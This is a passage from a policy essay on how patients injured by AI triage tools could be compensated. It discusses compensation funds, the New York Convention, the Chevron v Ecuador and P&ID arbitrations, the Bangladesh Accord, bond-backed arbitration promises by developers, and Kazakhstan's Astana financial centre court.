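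An AI compensation fund could follow the American vaccine programme, which has a table of injuries and time limits. The law presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury if it began within the set time. Similarly, the fund could presume that a triage tool caused the harm if the tool gave a patient low priority and she had a heart attack within 48 hours. The fund would pay some patients whom no doctor could have helped, but a clerk could approve most claims from the hospital's records within weeks.

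The fund should publish how many people it has paid for each product. A hospital could then see that one tool has led to 40 payments and a similar tool to three, and the public could ask why both developers pay the same. This works only if hospitals keep the rankings. If a hospital cannot produce the record, the fund should presume that the rank was low. Otherwise, a hospital could avoid claims by deleting its logs.

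The law can also let the fund pay the patient first and then sue a developer that broke the safety rules. The patient would not have to face the developer in court, and a state fund would be harder to intimidate than she is. If the judge protects the developer anyway, the patient keeps her money, and the other developers or the taxpayers bear the loss.

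## Arbitration in place of courts

Insurers and funds can pay routine claims, but somebody has to decide disputed ones. In arbitration, the parties agree in writing to let a private tribunal of one or more arbitrators decide their dispute and to accept its decision, called an award. Larger cases usually have three arbitrators. Each side picks one, and those two or an outside body pick the third, called the president.

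The parties also choose a seat, the place whose courts supervise the arbitration and can annul the award. A hospital in Almaty and a developer in California can choose London even if nobody involved goes there.

The New York Convention of 1958 makes arbitration awards valuable by making them enforceable abroad. Courts in its more than 170 member countries, including the United States, China, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, must enforce awards made in other member countries without reconsidering who was right. They can refuse only on limited grounds, for example if the loser never agreed to arbitrate or had no chance to present its case, if a court at the legal seat of the arbitration annulled the award, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy. No treaty, including the 2019 Hague convention, makes court judgments enforceable as widely.

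Arbitration still depends on judges. A judge at the seat hears challenges to the award, and a judge in a country where the loser has assets orders the loser to pay. But the parties choose the seat, and the winner can choose where to collect if the loser has assets in several countries.

### Contracts between companies

Most arbitration is commercial, meaning companies agree in a contract to arbitrate their disputes. In July 2023 a tribunal ruled for a travel company, Horse Tours, against Iraqi Airways and Iraq's transport ministry. According to Transnational Dispute Management's *Horse Tours and Travel SAE v Iraqi Airways Company* (2026), on 24 July 2026 the company asked a federal court in Washington to enforce the award, two days before the three-year US deadline for doing so.

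Commercial arbitration can help injured people indirectly. For example, a Vietnamese clinic that has to compensate a patient may have a contract that requires the AI developer to reimburse it. If the contract provides for arbitration in Singapore, the clinic can enforce an award against the developer in California. A clinic that expects to be reimbursed has less reason to fight the patient's claim.

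Arbitration clauses can also hurt the weaker party. Many American companies require customers to arbitrate one at a time, which makes small claims too expensive to bring, and the US Supreme Court upheld such a clause in 2011. The woman in the triage case never signed a contract with the developer, so she has no arbitration clause to help or hurt her.

### Chevron v Ecuador

Investor–state arbitration lets a foreign company bring a claim against a country's government under a treaty between that country and the company's home country. The treaty usually promises foreign investors fair treatment, including by the courts.

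A subsidiary of the American oil company Texaco drilled in the Ecuadorian Amazon from the 1960s until 1990 and spilled about 17 million gallons of crude oil, according to Inside Climate News' *Latest Twist in Chevron's Amazon Pollution Saga*. In the 1990s the company agreed on a clean-up with Ecuador's government, which released it from environmental claims. Meanwhile, residents sued in New York, but Texaco persuaded the American courts to send the case to Ecuador. In 2003, 48 residents sued Chevron, which had bought Texaco, in the oil town of Lago Agrio.

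In February 2011 Judge Nicolás Zambrano ordered Chevron to pay $18.2 billion. Nearly half was punitive damages, which Chevron could have avoided by apologising. Ecuador's National Court of Justice removed the punitive damages in 2013, leaving about $9.5 billion. Chevron had few assets in Ecuador, so the residents tried and failed to collect in Argentina, Brazil and Canada.

Chevron sued the residents' lawyers in New York, arguing that they had bought the judgment. The trial judge agreed in 2014. According to JURIST's *Federal appeals court rules for Chevron in Ecuador pollution case* (2016), he concluded that the legal team had secretly written the judgment and offered Zambrano $500,000 to sign it. The federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit (2016), upheld his order barring the defendants from enforcing the judgment in the United States. The lawyers have denied some of the allegations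 and argued that other conduct was legal in Ecuador.

Chevron had also started an arbitration in The Hague in 2009, under the treaty between the United States and Ecuador. The arbitrators reached a similar conclusion in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Second Partial Award on Track II* (2018). They found that the residents' representatives had written material parts of the judgment in return for a promise to pay Zambrano from the proceeds. The judgment drew on internal documents from the residents' legal team, which nobody had filed in court. Chevron had paid one important witness, a former judge who later admitted exaggerating, but the tribunal called the evidence as a whole overwhelming. It also found evidence that Zambrano had been willing to sell the ruling to Chevron, which declined.

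The tribunal held Ecuador responsible because Zambrano had acted as a judge and the higher courts had left his judgment standing. It did not find that the government had directed him, or that all of Ecuador's courts were corrupt. It ordered Ecuador to make the judgment unenforceable, but left residents free to sue over their own injuries.

In November 2025 the tribunal decided what Ecuador owed Chevron, which had claimed $793.9 million in legal fees and expenses. After a correction in February 2026, the total was $175.7 million plus $39.4 million in interest, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on the Respondent's Request for Correction and Interpretation* (2026). For the lawsuit in New York, Chevron had asked for $323.2 million and got $32.9 million. IISD, a think tank that wants to reform investor–state arbitration, reports in *Chevron to collect over USD 200 million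 in decade-old arbitration* that the tribunal allowed fees for only a few of Chevron's many law firms and deducted what an honest trial would have cost.

Chevron asked a federal court in Washington on 17 July 2026 to enforce its arbitration award against Ecuador. The award was then worth $224.3 million with interest, according to Alvear's *Chevron demanda a Ecuador en EE. UU. para cobrar un laudo arbitral* (2026).

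In an earlier case, Texaco had filed several contract lawsuits against Ecuador in the 1990s, and Ecuador's courts left them undecided for years. In 2011 another tribunal awarded Chevron $96 million (Insurance Journal, 2015). The award had grown to $106 million by the time the US Supreme Court declined to hear Ecuador's appeal in 2016 (National Law Review).

Chevron has won compensation for both a corrupt judgment and slow courts. The people living with the pollution have received nothing from the company, according to Inside Climate News. They cannot use the treaty, because it protects only investors. Ecuador's taxpayers, including those residents, will have to pay Chevron for a fraud by one judge and a group of private lawyers.

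An AI developer facing a political judgment like those against Google in Russia could use the same route, but only if its home country has a suitable treaty and the developer has an investment in the country it is suing. Selling a triage tool online might not count as an investment. The treaty would not help patients and might make their courts worse. Tom Ginsburg, who co-edited *Rule by Law*, argued in 2005 that investors who can avoid local courts have less reason to press governments to improve them. Martinez (2026) reports in *A Court Reopens Ecuador to Arbitration Voters Twice Rejected* that Ecuador's top court made this kind of arbitration possible again in June, after Ecuadorians had twice voted against allowing it.

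### Clothing brands in Bangladesh

Victims, or organisations acting for them, can sometimes use arbitration too. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The factories inside supplied foreign brands, which had no contracts with the workers.

In May 2013, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which more than 200 companies eventually joined. Each brand promised to make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs, and to help make the repairs affordable. If a brand broke its promise, the unions could take the dispute to a joint committee and then to arbitration. They could enforce an award in the brand's home country, so they did not need Bangladesh's courts to rule against the garment industry, whose factory owners included many members of parliament.

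In 2016 two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, brought arbitration cases against two brands. IndustriALL says the unions argued that one brand had not required its factories to fix hazards in time. A hearing was due in March 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, but both brands settled first. One agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 into a fund that supports workers. IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases* (2018) reports that by July 2018 the brands had met all the terms and the tribunal closed both cases.

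The tribunal refused the unions' request to name the brands in the Bangladesh Accord arbitrations, according to Freshfields' *Update on Bangladesh Accord and landmark arbitration rulings*, and the public still does not know who they were. Money from the cases paid for repairs and did not compensate anyone for an injury. But the unions had two advantages that an injured patient lacks. They had the money and expertise to bring a claim, and the brands had agreed to arbitrate before any dispute arose.

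Bangladesh's courts could still interfere with the inspections. In 2018 the High Court ordered the Accord's office in Dhaka to close, and in 2020 a local body took over its work. The arbitrations did not depend on that office because the tribunal sat in The Hague and the brands' money was abroad.

### Rules for human rights claims

Ordinary arbitration rules suit two companies with similar resources. The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration, which a group led by the former international judge Bruno Simma published in December 2019, adapt the United Nations' standard rules to disputes in which one side may be poor or frightened. Four of the changes would matter to an injured patient:

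- If a party faces obstacles such as poverty, language or fear of reprisals, the tribunal must make sure that it can present its case effectively.
- The tribunal can hide a witness's identity.
- Hearings and awards are generally public, with exceptions for safety and confidential information.
- The parties agree to treat their dispute as commercial. China, Vietnam and the United States, among others, apply the New York Convention only to disputes that their own law considers commercial, and a judge might not put a heart attack in that category.

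The rules apply only if both sides agree, so a company can refuse to take part. Few companies have a reason to offer arbitration to people they might injure, and few if any public cases have used the rules.

### Consent as the price of entering a market

A government could require developers to sign a public promise, before selling a triage tool, to arbitrate with anyone who says the tool injured them. A patient would accept the offer by filing a claim. Investor–state arbitration already works this way. Ecuador made a standing offer to American investors in its treaty with the United States, and Chevron accepted it by starting a case. The New York Convention also covers disputes outside contracts, as long as the parties have agreed in writing to arbitrate them.

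The promise would have to settle several things in advance:

- **The seat.** It should be in a country with independent courts, such as the Netherlands or Singapore.
- **The arbitrators.** An institution abroad should appoint them. If the parties did, arbitrators might favour the developer, which could appoint them again in later cases.
- **The liability rule.** The developer would be strictly liable for injuries that the tool caused. Otherwise the arbitrators might apply a local rule that requires proof of fault.
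- **The patient's choice.** She could still go to her own courts instead, but not to both.
- **The bond.** A bank abroad would guarantee a fixed sum and pay patients when they present an award.

Suppose the tool injures 40 patients a year, each loses €50,000, and claims take a year to decide. About €2 million of claims would be open at any time, so a bond of €5 million would cover a bad year. If the bank charges 2 per cent, the bond costs €100,000 a year, which the developer can afford if it earns €30 million a year from the tool. The bond should stay in place for several years after the developer leaves the country, because some patients will discover their injuries late.

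A €5 million bond would not cover a disaster. If 1,000 patients each lost €50,000, it would pay the first 100 in full or everyone a tenth. Patients would have to enforce any unpaid part of their awards against the developer's own assets, which the New York Convention makes possible if the assets are in California. If the developer is a start-up with no assets, the bond is all they can get, so the government should also require insurance.

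Even so, the threat of arbitration could make the developer careful. In the earlier example, the developer saved money by skipping €5 million of tests because most of its 1,000 victims got only €1,000 each. If 82 patients win €50,000 each in arbitration and the other 918 accept €1,000 each, the developer pays just over €5 million, which is more than the tests would have cost.

### Would it work?

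Cost is the first difficulty. Three arbitrators and two teams of lawyers can easily cost more than a €50,000 claim is worth. One arbitrator who reads the hospital's records and hears the patient by video might cost €4,000. The developer should pay, since a patient who cannot work may not have the money.

Making the developer pay for each case could force it to settle weak claims. The American delivery company DoorDash required its couriers to arbitrate individually. When more than 5,000 of them filed claims, the fees came to about $9.5 million, and in 2020 a judge ordered the company to arbitrate. Test cases would reduce the cost, because a tribunal could decide once whether the tool ranks women with jaw pain too low, and later arbitrators would decide only whether that ranking harmed a particular patient.

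Secrecy would be more dangerous in medicine than it was in the Accord cases, because other hospitals need to know which tool is failing. The developer's promise should therefore require publication of every award, with the tool's name and version but without the patient's name.

Secrecy also makes fraud harder to detect. In 2010 Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a little-known company registered in the British Virgin Islands, agreed to build a gas-processing plant in Nigeria. It never built the plant, and Nigeria never supplied the gas. In 2017 arbitrators in London awarded P&ID $6.6 billion, mostly for lost profits, and interest had raised this to about $11 billion by 2023.

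That October an English judge, Robin Knowles, found that P&ID had bribed a Nigerian official, given the arbitrators false evidence and obtained Nigeria's confidential legal documents during the case. The court set the award aside. Nigeria had brought its challenge almost three years late, but the court had allowed it because of the evidence of fraud. Knowles was also troubled that the arbitrators had seen so little of this. Nigeria's lawyers had defended the case badly, and because the hearings were private, outsiders had no chance to notice.

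English judges could set aside the P&ID award only because the arbitration was seated in England. If it had been seated in a country where P&ID could also bribe the judges, Nigeria would have had to fight the award separately wherever P&ID tried to collect. Injury claims could attract smaller frauds. An agent might buy forged hospital records and file 200 false claims, or a developer might delete the logs that prove a genuine claim. Both frauds are harder if an independent company abroad receives a copy of each ranking when the tool makes it, with the patient's name removed.

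Local courts may also refuse to enforce awards, and they can easily describe an award against a national champion as contrary to public policy. Since 1995, a lower court in China that wants to refuse a foreign award has had to report the case upwards, and only the Supreme People's Court can approve the refusal. Like China's other court reforms, this helps only against local favouritism. Enforcing an award elsewhere can also take years. A Ukrainian state-owned oil company is still trying to collect about $5 billion from Russia in a dispute more than a decade old, according to *Judge Won't Stay Ukrainian Oil Company's $5B Award Petition Against Russia* (Mealey's, a legal news service, 2026).

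The bond avoids this problem because a bank in Singapore does not need a Kazakh judge's permission to pay a patient. But the government can still interfere by ordering hospitals to withhold records, threatening patients who file claims, or excusing a favoured developer from the promise. The design also does not cover state hospitals unless the government makes the same promise for them.

A government that controls its judges might still accept arbitration for claims against foreign developers, because it compensates citizens at no cost to the treasury. Foreign developers might accept it if it kept injury claims out of courts they distrust. The government has much less reason to impose arbitration on a state-owned developer, whose victims may need it most. If the rule covers only foreign firms, those firms may bring investor–state claims for discrimination.

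### Courts with foreign judges

Some governments have instead created special courts and appointed foreign judges to them. Kazakhstan opened one in 2018 for the Astana International Financial Centre, a business zone in the capital. The court works in English, follows procedures modelled on England's and is separate from the country's other courts. Its first chief justice was Harry Woolf, formerly England's most senior judge. It hears disputes between companies in the zone, and other disputes if both sides agree. An AI developer could therefore promise to accept the court's decisions on injury claims, just as it could promise to arbitrate them.

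| | Arbitration with a bond abroad | Astana financial centre's court |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the decision-makers? | An institution abroad | Kazakhstan's president |
| Can the public follow the case? | Only if the developer's promise requires it | Generally yes |
| Can the loser appeal? | Rarely on the merits | Yes, with permission |
| How does the patient collect in Kazakhstan? | From the bond, or through the ordinary courts | Bailiffs enforce the judgment like any other |
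| How does she collect abroad? | Under the New York Convention | Under each country's own rules on foreign judgments |

The Astana court would suit claims against developers with assets in Kazakhstan, and its published judgments would help later patients. The judges' careers and pensions are mostly outside Kazakhstan, so the government has less power over them than over local judges, but the president appoints them and can replace them. A patient would also need somebody to translate her records and argue in English.

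Governments elsewhere seem to tolerate such courts mainly in commercial disputes. Dubai's financial centre has a similar court, which for some years also helped creditors collect from companies outside the centre. In 2016 Dubai's ruler set up a committee to settle conflicts between that court and the ordinary courts, and it usually sided with the latter. In Hong Kong, retired British judges have long sat on the highest court. Two resigned in June 2024, and one, Jonathan Sumption, wrote that judges there could no longer freely rule against the government in cases it cared about.

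A foreign judge can resign to warn the public that a court has lost its independence, but patients with open claims would then lose the judge they trusted. The developer's promise could protect them by providing for arbitration of their claims abroad if the government closes the court, narrows its powers or dismisses its judges.
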